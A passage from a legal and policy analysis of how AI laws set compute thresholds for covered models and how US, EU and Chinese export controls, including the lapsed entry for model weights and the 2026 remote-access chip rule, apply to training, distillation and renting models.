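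**Merging weights.** Developers can combine two models of the same design by averaging their weights. For models with 100 billion weights, this takes a few hundred billion operations, which a laptop can perform in minutes or less. On an ordinary reading, averaging is not training, since no data passes through the model. But the merged model "was trained" in the sense that the two original models were, and the statutes do not specify how to add up their training compute. Suppose both started from the same base model, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and each had a further 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning. The total is 7 × 10^25 FLOP if the base is counted once, which is below California's threshold, but 1.2 × 10^26 if it is counted twice, which is above it. The lower figure is more sensible because the base run happened only once. Legislators could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the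 statute.

**Training spread over many sites.** These laws count all the compute used to train a model, wherever the training happens, so a developer gains nothing by dividing a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP equally among ten data centres. A rule that counted compute by building would be easier to avoid. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also had a trigger for data centres with a capacity above 10^20 operations a second, as Caputo recounts. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that is 100,000 chips in one place, so two sites of 60,000 chips would each have stayed below the threshold.

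Splitting the run among independent companies is a more serious problem. If ten firms each contribute a tenth, no firm has used 10^26 operations. The words "initiated the training of" in both California's law and the July bill would probably cover a firm that organised the project, but a loose group of volunteers may have no organiser. The U.S. House of Representatives bill combines the revenue and spending of a company and its affiliates, but not their computing power, so related companies could argue that each company's computing power should be counted separately.

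A model with 100 billion weights performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a direct answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and a chain of reasoning of 100,000 tokens takes 100 times as many. The longer attempt is often much better, though the weights have not changed. No ordinary meaning of "training" covers this extra computing at the time of use, and the EU preamble counts only computing done before deployment.

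Caputo argues that reasoning models undermine compute thresholds for this reason, and that the EU's phrase about cumulative computation would have to be read very broadly to include them. The objection is sound for computation at the time of use but overstated for computation used to make the model. Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, which California names and the EU's "such as" easily covers. The attempts the model generates during that process should also count, because the algorithm needs them to adjust the weights.

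A test based on performance handles this case better, because officials applying the benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 can let a model reason for as long as they like. Another approach is to give an authority power over the whole process. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, which would let a federal AI centre require companies to set and keep to limits on capability growth or on the inputs to development. Such a power could extend to distillation, merging or computing at the time of use without naming any of them, but like other open-ended rules, it would leave companies less certain about what is covered.

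### How a fixed threshold loses coverage

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, through better architectures, cleaner data and better training methods. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If h is the halving time in months, a developer who wants to match, t months later, what 10^26 FLOP achieves today needs

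C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/h)

If the compute requirement halves every eight months, it falls to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.25 × 10^25 after two. The table shows how much these figures change with the halving time.

| Halving time | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |

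The training run on 20,000 chips described earlier takes about 145 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. After two years at the middle rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 18 days. If an hour on one chip rents for $2, the cost drops from about $139 million to $17 million. A statute that kept its threshold at 10^26 FLOP would cover the first model but not the second, equally capable one.

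These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, so their estimate leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning, and the true rate may be faster. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale and that small models had improved far more slowly. Coverage may therefore erode quickly just below the threshold and more slowly far below it.

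Erosion of the threshold frees the companies that follow the leaders, while the leaders stay above it because they spend more on each generation. A legislature can tolerate this for years if it worries about the most capable model in the world, but not if it worries about a fixed danger, such as a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, because training a model with that ability costs less every year.

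A threshold set in dollars drifts even faster than one set in FLOP. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, Broadband Breakfast reports. At $2 per chip-hour and the same chip speed as before, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the price of computing halves, it buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would then rise in FLOP while the compute needed for a given ability falls.

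Legislatures have provided for updates, but not always usefully. The Commission can amend the EU threshold by secondary legislation. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the state legislature. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

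The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold by regulation but never lower it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) presents this as part of a narrow rulemaking authority, and this limit protects developers from an official who wants to regulate ever smaller models. The power to raise the threshold would also keep it from covering companies that no longer pose a catastrophic risk. But the bill instructs the same official to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mostly a reason to lower the threshold. The official would have to review the figure at least every two years. At the middle rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls eightfold between reviews, and only a new Act of Congress could lower the threshold in response.

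### The case for a number

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training begins. Engineers have to choose the number of weights and training tokens in advance, and they can easily estimate the training compute from their product. They cannot calculate what the finished model will be able to do in the same way. Performance on a dangerous task depends on how testers prompt the model and what tools they give it, and someone may discover an ability months after release.

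How a law defines covered models matters most where the penalties are severe. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the bill defines superintelligence by abilities such as accelerating AI research or continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. An executive can check the compute threshold from a planning document, but a model might meet the definition of superintelligence without its developers having intended or expected it.

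Numerical thresholds also exempt small developers with very little paperwork. A university group running 500 chips of the kind described above for a full year at 40 per cent of their top speed would perform about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is below every threshold mentioned here, though the group could still be covered if it started from someone else's large model. Under a rule about "dangerous" models, the same group might have to pay for an evaluation to prove that it was exempt. Caputo, although critical of the existing thresholds, credits them with sparing small developers, and adds that regulators can track the scarce chips and energy that large runs need.

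The strength of this defence depends on what the compute threshold is for. Training compute is a poor measure of danger and is getting worse, but a threshold for deciding which companies must test their models and report the results only has to be roughly right. A somewhat outdated figure does limited harm if an authority can add the models it misses, as the EU's designation power is meant to allow. That power makes the rules less predictable, since a company that trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP cannot be sure that the Commission won't designate the model. But the criteria are public, and a designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons.

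## What counts as exporting a model

After training a model, a developer has a file of weights that it can send, sell, store or rent out. Many of these activities involve engineers who are foreign citizens, or servers or customers in other countries. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat some of these activities as exports but not others. From January 2025 to November 2026, the regulations' Commerce Control List also included an entry for the weights of advanced models, the only entry for model weights it has ever contained.

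### The acts that the regulations define

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, emailing an attachment abroad, carrying a laptop out of the country in hand luggage and downloading a file to a foreign server can all be exports. A transfer to a foreign person inside the United States can also be an export, called a deemed export. The regulations treat it as going to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a transfer to an engineer from Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada.

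Suppose an American developer sends model weights to a bank in Tokyo under a licence. If the bank forwards the weights to its branch in Singapore, that is a reexport. If it passes them to an insurer in Osaka, or keeps them but switches from using them to detect fraud to using them to design weapons, that is an in-country transfer.

Section 734.15 defines "release" separately. A company releases technology or source code when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or when the company and that person exchange it in speech or writing. Walking past a rack of servers is not a release, because it reveals no technology or code. Handing over a password or decryption key can need the same licence as handing over the file, if the person providing it knows that this will lead to an unlicensed release.

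The regulations also exempt some files that do cross the border. Storing weights abroad does not count as exporting them if the developer encrypts them end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately store them in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. This helps with backups but not with serving customers from foreign servers, which have to decrypt the weights before they can run the model.

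Deemed exports don't include object code, the form of a program that a machine executes. A foreign engineer can therefore use a compiled program in a California office without a licence, although emailing the same program to the engineer's home country would be an export. Weights don't fit well into the categories of source code and object code. Nobody writes them, and no compiler produces them, but a machine runs them much as it runs object code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) resolved this for the most advanced models by listing their weights as technology, which deemed exports can include.

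### Entry 4E091

Entry 4E091, where "E" stands for technology, covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, with several exclusions. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose this figure partly because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

The worldwide licence requirement had an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights without a licence in most of the world if they met security requirements. BIS would refuse licences for other companies by default. It reasoned that a terrorist group with one stolen copy could have the model's full abilities permanently, and that further copies would be hard to stop.

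BIS also exempted deemed exports to people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. The National Law Review describes this as an exemption for "permanent regular employees". Without it, an American laboratory would have needed licences for many of its own researchers.

Technical notes to the entry set out how to count operations and treated distillation more strictly than the state laws do. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too.

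In the distillation example given earlier, the small model took 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and a larger model used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to write the training text. If the larger model had closed weights and took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the small model's total under 4E091 was about 2.04 × 10^26, which put its weights above the threshold. If the larger model had open weights, the total was only about 4.4 × 10^24. A developer could therefore avoid the control by training on text from an open-weight model, which anyone could already do.

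In the same note, BIS stated that no training operation should count more than once. It was addressing generated data, but the wording is general enough to cover the earlier example of two merged models, so their common base would count only once.

### Published weights and models built on them

Published technology and software are outside the EAR, and 4E091 likewise did not cover published model weights. Under section 734.7, information is published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance from an open website. Weights released under a licence that forbids redistribution might therefore not count as published, even if the developer calls the model open.

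BIS also gave policy reasons for excluding open-weight models. In January 2025 it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights to small companies, safety researchers and others outweighed the risks. It committed to keep monitoring those risks.

Another exclusion covered closed models that BIS described as "less powerful" than the most powerful open model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. The operative note, however, based the exemption on training operations. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model on a range of common benchmarks.

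These tests can produce different results. Suppose matching the best open model would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations by published methods, and a laboratory with better secret methods trains a stronger model with 1.2 × 10^26. The note exempts that model, though it is more capable than any open model. BIS knew that closed developers had such methods, because it cited them as a reason closed models were ahead.

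The note added that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so if a stronger open release raised the level at which control began, better training methods could not lower it again. An exporter could classify its own model using official guidance or ask BIS for a ruling.

The hardest exclusion to apply concerned a closed model built on an open one. The entry covered such a model only if the additional training exceeded

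A = max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25 × B)

where A is the allowance in operations and B is the number from which the exporter takes 25 per cent. BIS's explanation of the rule gave 2 × 10^25 as the fixed figure, but the text of the entry had 2.5 × 10^25, and the entry is the binding part.

Lawyers disagreed about what B meant. The entry referred to "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", but it had both a Note 2 and a Technical Note 2. Note 2 contained the comparison with the best published model, so the National Law Review article took B to be the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. Technical Note 2 defined how to count a model's own operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* took B to be the total training operations, which fits Technical Note 2 better.

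The table shows three cases, on the assumption that the open model is the most advanced one published and that matching it would take as many operations as its developer used.

| Open model | Added training | Total | Allowance if B is the total | Allowance if B is the best open model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Controlled |
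| 8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Not controlled |
| 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Depends on the reading |

The arithmetic supports the National Law Review's reading. The entry applied only to models with a total of at least 10^26 operations, and a quarter of that is 2.5 × 10^25. If B were the total, the percentage would always equal or exceed the fixed figure, so BIS would have had no reason to include it. Courts dislike readings that make words redundant, as the Supreme Court showed in the tariff case. But the word "defined" fits Technical Note 2, which gives a definition, better than Note 2, which describes a comparison. An exporter could not have been sure of winning with either argument.

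If Perkins Coie was right, the American rule set the same threshold for modified models as the European one, because a quarter of the total training is the same as a third of the original training. But the American wording was better suited to cases where several firms modify a model in turn. It appears to count all the training added since the weights were last published, so if three firms each added a little and kept the results closed, their additions would be counted together.

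### Weights trained abroad

An American company could have avoided a purely domestic control by training its model in another country. BIS closed this gap with a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to foreign-made goods because of the American technology used to make them. Here the product was a file of weights, and the "plant" that made it was a data centre. BIS treated the advanced chips and servers inside as major components of the plant, so if US export law covered that hardware, it also covered weights above the threshold that the hardware produced.

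A Brazilian company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on such chips in São Paulo would therefore have needed an American licence to send a copy to Argentina. It would also have needed one to give a copy to another Brazilian company, since the entry covered in-country transfers. Both requirements would have applied even if no American took part. Further training on uncontrolled hardware would not have removed the licence requirement, and neither would quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision to save memory.

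Chinese chips might not have been a safe alternative. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, risked violating the EAR.

BIS issued guidance on a case that the definitions cover less easily. An American cloud company might train a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and hand over the weights in Virginia. The file has not left the country, but the subsidiary may well send it to its parent. BIS listed this as a "red flag", a sign that an exporter should enquire further. The cloud company was to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply for one. Otherwise it might have helped with a violation, even though its own work was domestic.

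### Eighteen months on paper

The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Its rescission was announced on 13 May, and the head of BIS told enforcement officers not to apply it in the meantime, according to Mondaq. BIS therefore never enforced the licence requirement for model weights.

The entry nevertheless stayed in the regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, the congressional audit agency, to examine the announcement, and Commerce replied that the framework would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rulemaking was complete. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final but found that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent this one.

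The remote access rule of November 2026 rescinded the framework, including the entry, as WilmerHale confirms. For eighteen months before that, a company that wanted to send covered weights abroad had to choose between following the printed regulation, which required a licence, and relying on an official promise not to enforce it. The promise was probably safe to rely on, but a closed list gives certainty only while officials apply it as written, and a company reading only the list would have misunderstood what the government required.

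Model weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, like nearly everything else in the country. But no entry on the Commerce Control List names them now, so a company can send most models to most countries without a licence unless an embargo or a catch-all control applies.

### Using a model without receiving it

Entry 4E091 deliberately left remote access unrestricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it wanted to control where weights were physically stored while letting people around the world keep using the models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. It expected this to preserve most of the benefits and reduce the risk of theft. A court deciding whether the entry covered rentals could have consulted the Bureau's explanation.

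BIS had followed the same approach to cloud computing since 2009, in advisory opinions that answer individual companies' questions. The 2009 opinion left rented computing capacity outside the EAR. A customer who uploads controlled technology to a foreign server may be exporting it, but that is the customer's responsibility. In 2011 BIS advised that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licences for foreign employees who looked after its systems. In 2014 BIS extended the reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading.

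Renting a model closely resembles the 2014 case. It does not reveal the weights to the customer, so under the ordinary meaning of "release" it is not a deemed export, even if the customer is a foreign citizen in Boston. The June 2026 order, which barred foreign nationals from using two models, is hard to reconcile with that reading.

Advisory opinions offer weaker protection than a regulation, because each applies to the facts one company presented and BIS can change its view. Cloud companies have nevertheless built their compliance systems around these opinions for nearly twenty years, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) points out. A change in BIS's view would affect many services unrelated to frontier AI.

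The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would make that change by statute. According to Crowell & Moring, it would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to items as well as their export, reexport and transfer, and to issue licences and impose penalties for remote access. The Act would add remote access to the activities the statute covers without changing the meaning of "export".

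The bill's supporters had rented chips in mind, and its effect on rented models is less clear. Kasanmascheff describes a power over remote access to covered equipment when use of that equipment could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. But an "item" in the Export Control Reform Act can be a commodity, software or technology. If the final wording kept "item", BIS could argue that a customer who queries a model has remote access to its weights. The customer would reply that using a model's answers is different from having access to its weights. Congress could prevent this dispute by mentioning model queries in the bill.

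The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but similar provisions were close to passing in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to it. The Act includes language meant to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, backed that language. Congress had not released the final text when Eastland reported on 4 December, so it was unclear how much of the House bill would survive. The provisions Eastland describes concern chips, so a foreign company that only queries an American model would probably fall outside them.

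### Hard cases

The cases below concern a closed American model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, more than it would take to match the best open model. The foreign party is Brazilian, because Brazil was not among the 18 partners and is not under a US arms embargo. The third column gives the answer under 4E091 as written.

| Case | Is it an export? | Licence under 4E091? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
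| The developer emails the weights to a firm in São Paulo | Yes | Yes, and BIS would presume refusal | The file leaves the country |
| The developer stores an encrypted backup in São Paulo and keeps the key | No, if it meets the encryption standard | No | Nobody there can read the file |
| The developer publishes the weights | Not once they are published | No | Published technology is outside the EAR |
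| A Brazilian employee opens the weights in California | Probably, if the weights are technology | No | The exemption for employees of American companies |
| A firm in São Paulo queries the model | No | No | Only the answers leave the country |
| The same firm pays the developer to fine-tune a private version | No, while the new weights stay on American servers | No | The customer receives no weights |

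The employee's case would be harder without the exemption. Someone who scrolls through a few of the numbers learns nothing about how the model works, so the developer could argue that opening the file reveals no technology. That argument fails if the employee takes a copy, because the copy is what 4E091 controlled. Now that the entry is gone, it is also debatable again whether weights are technology at all. If a court thought they were closer to object code, a developer could give a copy to a foreign citizen in California without making a deemed export. The developer would be exporting only if it sent the file abroad itself.

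The model's answer to a firm's query could still be an export of technology if it contains unpublished instructions for making a listed item, just as an email from an engineer could be. The developer would then need to know what answers the customer had received, which is difficult with millions of conversations a day. This rule applies to each answer separately and covers dangerous answers only if they contain controlled technology, so it does not make access to the model an export.

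Oddly, the developer needed a licence to send the weights to one firm in São Paulo but not to publish them on a website where anyone, including that firm, could download them. BIS has made exceptions to the published-information rule before, so some encryption software and certain computer files for making guns remain subject to the EAR after publication. It could add a similar exception for model weights, but would probably face the free-speech objections that publishers of encryption code raised in the 1990s.

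## Catch-all powers and how they work

No entry on the Commerce Control List names model weights any more, but an American developer may still need a licence to send them abroad under a catch-all control. Such a control works in four steps:

1. A company plans to export an item that falls under the country's export law but is not on a control list.
2. Something about the transaction triggers the control. The exporter may know that the buyer has a forbidden use in mind, the buyer's name may be on a published list, or the government may send the exporter a notice.
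3. The company applies for a licence, which the authority grants, grants with conditions or refuses.
4. If the company exports without a licence, it faces a penalty. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) allows civil fines of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

An exporter can tell whether a control list covers its product by examining the product, but to comply with a catch-all it also has to find out about the customer.

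### Iraq's purchases in the 1980s

In the 1980s Iraq bought a great deal of equipment for its chemical, missile and nuclear programmes from companies in Western Europe and the United States. Its agents ordered machine tools, furnaces, electronics and chemicals, often through front companies that claimed the goods were for civilian use. Some of this equipment was not on any control list, or performed just below the level that required a licence. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found a nuclear weapons programme far larger than Western governments had suspected.

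Extending control lists to every lathe and pump would have forced governments to license much of the world's trade in machinery. In December 1990 the US government instead announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which required a licence for unlisted items if the exporter knew they were going to a chemical, biological or missile project. The European Union put a similar clause in its first common regulation on dual-use goods in 1994.

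### Part 744 of the US regulations

The American catch-alls are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) gives the text as it stood in March 2024. Under section 744.2, a company needs a licence to send any item subject to the EAR to most countries if it knows that the item will help, directly or indirectly, with nuclear explosives. Sections 744.3 and 744.4 set the same rule for missiles and drones and for chemical and biological weapons. Because nearly everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, these sections can apply to a box of screws or a language model.

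The catch-all powers leave uses and places much less open than items. Section 744.3 covers rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in a named group of countries, and in almost all countries it covers those that carry weapons of mass destruction. The rule on military end uses covered every item subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but only the items in a supplement for China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Under that rule, unlisted model weights would probably have needed a licence for an ordinary Russian army unit but not for a Chinese one. If the Chinese unit did intelligence work, a separate section on military intelligence would have applied.

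An exporter can "know" something under the EAR without being certain of it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the definition includes awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. If an exporter knows that its item will go into a drone in one of the named countries but cannot find out the drone's range, section 744.3 still requires a licence.

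The Entity List names companies, institutes and people whom the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Each entry states which items need a licence, and many entries cover everything subject to the EAR. Officials have wide discretion over whom to add, but once they publish a name, exporters can check for it. The list therefore gives exporters almost as much certainty as a list of goods.

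BIS may also inform a company that it needs a licence for a specific export, or for sending specified items to a certain end user, because of an "unacceptable risk" of a forbidden use. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. Under the 2024 text, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can issue one or direct that one be issued. If the official gives notice by telephone, a signed letter must follow within two working days. A shipment already on its way must stop. An exporter that knows of a forbidden use must apply for a licence whether or not BIS has written to it.

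The government can use a letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company with immediate effect. In August 2022 it told the chip company Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, citing the risk of military use. Until then, Nvidia had sold the A100 to ordinary Chinese customers without a licence. The letter was a stopgap while BIS wrote a rule, published about six weeks later, that put chips of this performance on the control list, where every company could read the requirement. In June 2026 the government again used a letter, this time to Anthropic about two AI models.

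BIS can also notify everyone at once by amending the regulations, as it did in October 2022 for Americans who were helping to make advanced chips in China. Such a notice is public and general, so it works much like new legislation. A private letter binds only the company that receives it, and competitors may keep selling similar products without knowing about it.

### Limits on support by US persons

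The catch-alls described so far depend on an item moving. Section 744.6 instead regulates what US persons do. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law and anyone inside the United States. They may not "support" certain weapons programmes without a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, this applies to project stages from design and development through production and operation to repair. "Support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist the programme, even if no item subject to the EAR is involved.

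The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended the prohibition to certain military-intelligence users. Congress later widened the statute to cover work for specific foreign military, security or intelligence services. The bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) relied on that change to propose adding ordinary military users, military production and civilian intelligence agencies.

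Section 744.6 comes closer than any other part of American law to controlling a rented model. If an American developer knowingly sells a foreign missile laboratory access to its model over the internet, no weights leave the country and, on the usual reading, the developer exports nothing. But it does perform a service that it knows may assist a missile programme, so a prosecutor could rely on the section without stretching the meaning of "export". The section would be irrelevant if the customer were a foreign bank or hospital.

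### Catch-alls in the European Union and China

Regulation 2021/821 controls the EU's exports of dual-use items, mostly through a list in its Annex I. Four articles allow controls on items outside that list.

| Article | Unlisted items covered | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any dual-use item | The authority informs the exporter of a possible use in weapons of mass destruction, a military use in a country under an arms embargo, or a use in illegally exported military goods |
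| 5 | Cyber-surveillance items | The authority informs the exporter of a possible use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law |
| 9 | Items that a member state chooses | The state controls them for public security, including preventing terrorism, or for human rights |
| 10 | Items on another member state's Article 9 list | The exporter's own authority informs it of a use that raises similar concerns |

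An American exporter that discovers a nuclear end use on its own needs a licence from that moment. Under Article 4, a European exporter in the same position must notify its national authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. The European company gets a definite answer, but it has to wait, and the 27 national authorities may decide differently. Member states can also extend the controls to exporters that only suspect a forbidden use.

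Article 5 is less useful against frontier models than its subject might suggest, because the regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. A general-purpose model can sort intercepted messages very well, but nobody designed it specially for that. A version that a firm has fine-tuned for a secret police force fits the definition better.

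Articles 9 and 10 let one government impose controls before the others agree. The Netherlands used Article 9 in 2023 to control advanced chipmaking machines that the common EU list did not cover. A member state could do the same for model weights, and Article 10 would let other states stop an exporter from avoiding the control by shipping from a neighbouring state. This is more an amendable list than a catch-all, because the government publishes what it adds.

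National authorities send the Commission figures on licences and refusals for its annual reports. These figures are a poor measure of how much a catch-all achieves, because a seller who receives a notice may drop the deal without applying for a licence, and the figures then omit it.

China's export controls combine a closed list with an open-ended catch-all. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires a licence for items on the control lists. Article 12 extends this requirement to unlisted items if the exporter knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that they may endanger national security and interests, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or be used for terrorism. "National security and interests" is far vaguer than a missile programme with a stated range. The law also counts services as items, so Chinese officials could apply it to remote access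 with less difficulty than American officials have had with US law.

China's separate Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export names particular technologies. A Chinese company may not export a prohibited technology, needs a licence to export a restricted one, and may generally export technologies that are not listed. In August 2020, while ByteDance was under American pressure to sell the video app TikTok, the government added technology for recommending content to individual users. A sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm then needed Beijing's approval. The government could have claimed that power under a vague clause, but because it published an entry, ByteDance and its potential buyers could know that such a sale needed approval.

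### The May 2025 statement

On 13 May 2025, when BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion framework, it also published a policy statement about training AI models on advanced chips. The statement created no new control. It explained when the existing catch-alls might apply to training for companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS named three activities:

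- exporting chips to a cloud provider that will use them for such training;
- changing the use of chips that a cloud provider already has, so that they serve such training;
- providing support for such training as a US person.

Each could need a licence if the company or person knew that the resulting model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That condition made the statement narrow in practice. A data centre can find out that its customer is Chinese and is training a large model, but it is much less likely to learn how the customer will use a general-purpose model, and the customer may not have decided. A Chinese company that rented chips to train a shopping assistant was outside the statement, even if an intelligence agency bought the same model a year later.

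### Section 744.24

Under the remote access rule of November 2026, the licence requirement no longer depends on the exporter knowing what a model is for. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they are destined for a data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to customers headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. This includes customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever they operate. BIS will consider applications case by case.

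Section 744.24 sits alongside the catch-alls in the regulations, but it applies only to listed items, mainly the chips in entry 3A090 and the servers in 4A090. Its description of the forbidden use is also fairly closed. The open-ended powers are in two accompanying provisions. One lets BIS send "is informed" letters about particular parties or transactions, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. The other, which is new, requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, and lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to that list.

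#### How much computing power the limit allows

The limit is 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 990 × 16 = 15,840. Adding up the chips,

757 × 15,840 = 11,990,880
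758 × 15,840 = 12,006,720

so a data centre can provide a Chinese company with 757 of these chips but needs a licence for 758. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) uses a slightly different figure for the chip, 15,832, and reaches the same answer. With Nvidia's newer B200, 334 chips are enough to pass the limit.

At 40 per cent of top speed, 757 H100s perform

757 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP a second.

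| Training run | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the small distilled model described earlier) | 14 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) | about 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | about 10.6 years |

Training with 8-bit operations can roughly double the speed, but the largest run would still take more than five years. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a company from training a frontier model on the chips it can rent without a licence. The company could still do plenty of fine-tuning and distillation, and could run a finished model at scale. Even at a tenth of top speed, the same 757 chips could generate about 375,000 tokens a second with a model of 100 billion weights. BIS gives both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule, but the limit is much more effective at restricting training.

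WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The 2025 framework would have let a company send one customer more than twice as much, 26,900,000 TPP a year, without a licence. However, that limit counted chips shipped, while the new threshold counts computing power that restricted companies can use.

#### Linked data centres and shared customers

The rule adds up access across "linked data centers", and a digital link is enough for data centers to count as linked. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes them as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole".

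A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected providers. The 3,500 chips would be awkward to use for a single training run but usable for answering customers' questions. If the company connected the sites to train one model across them, the sites might count as linked data centres, and each provider might need a licence even if it didn't know about the others.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) also notes that it is unclear whether the rule requires a data centre to add together the access it gives to separate restricted customers. If it need not, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 chips at the same site without a licence. If it must, a contract with a second small customer could create a licence requirement for the first. A data centre would be wise to assume that it must until BIS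 clarifies the rule.

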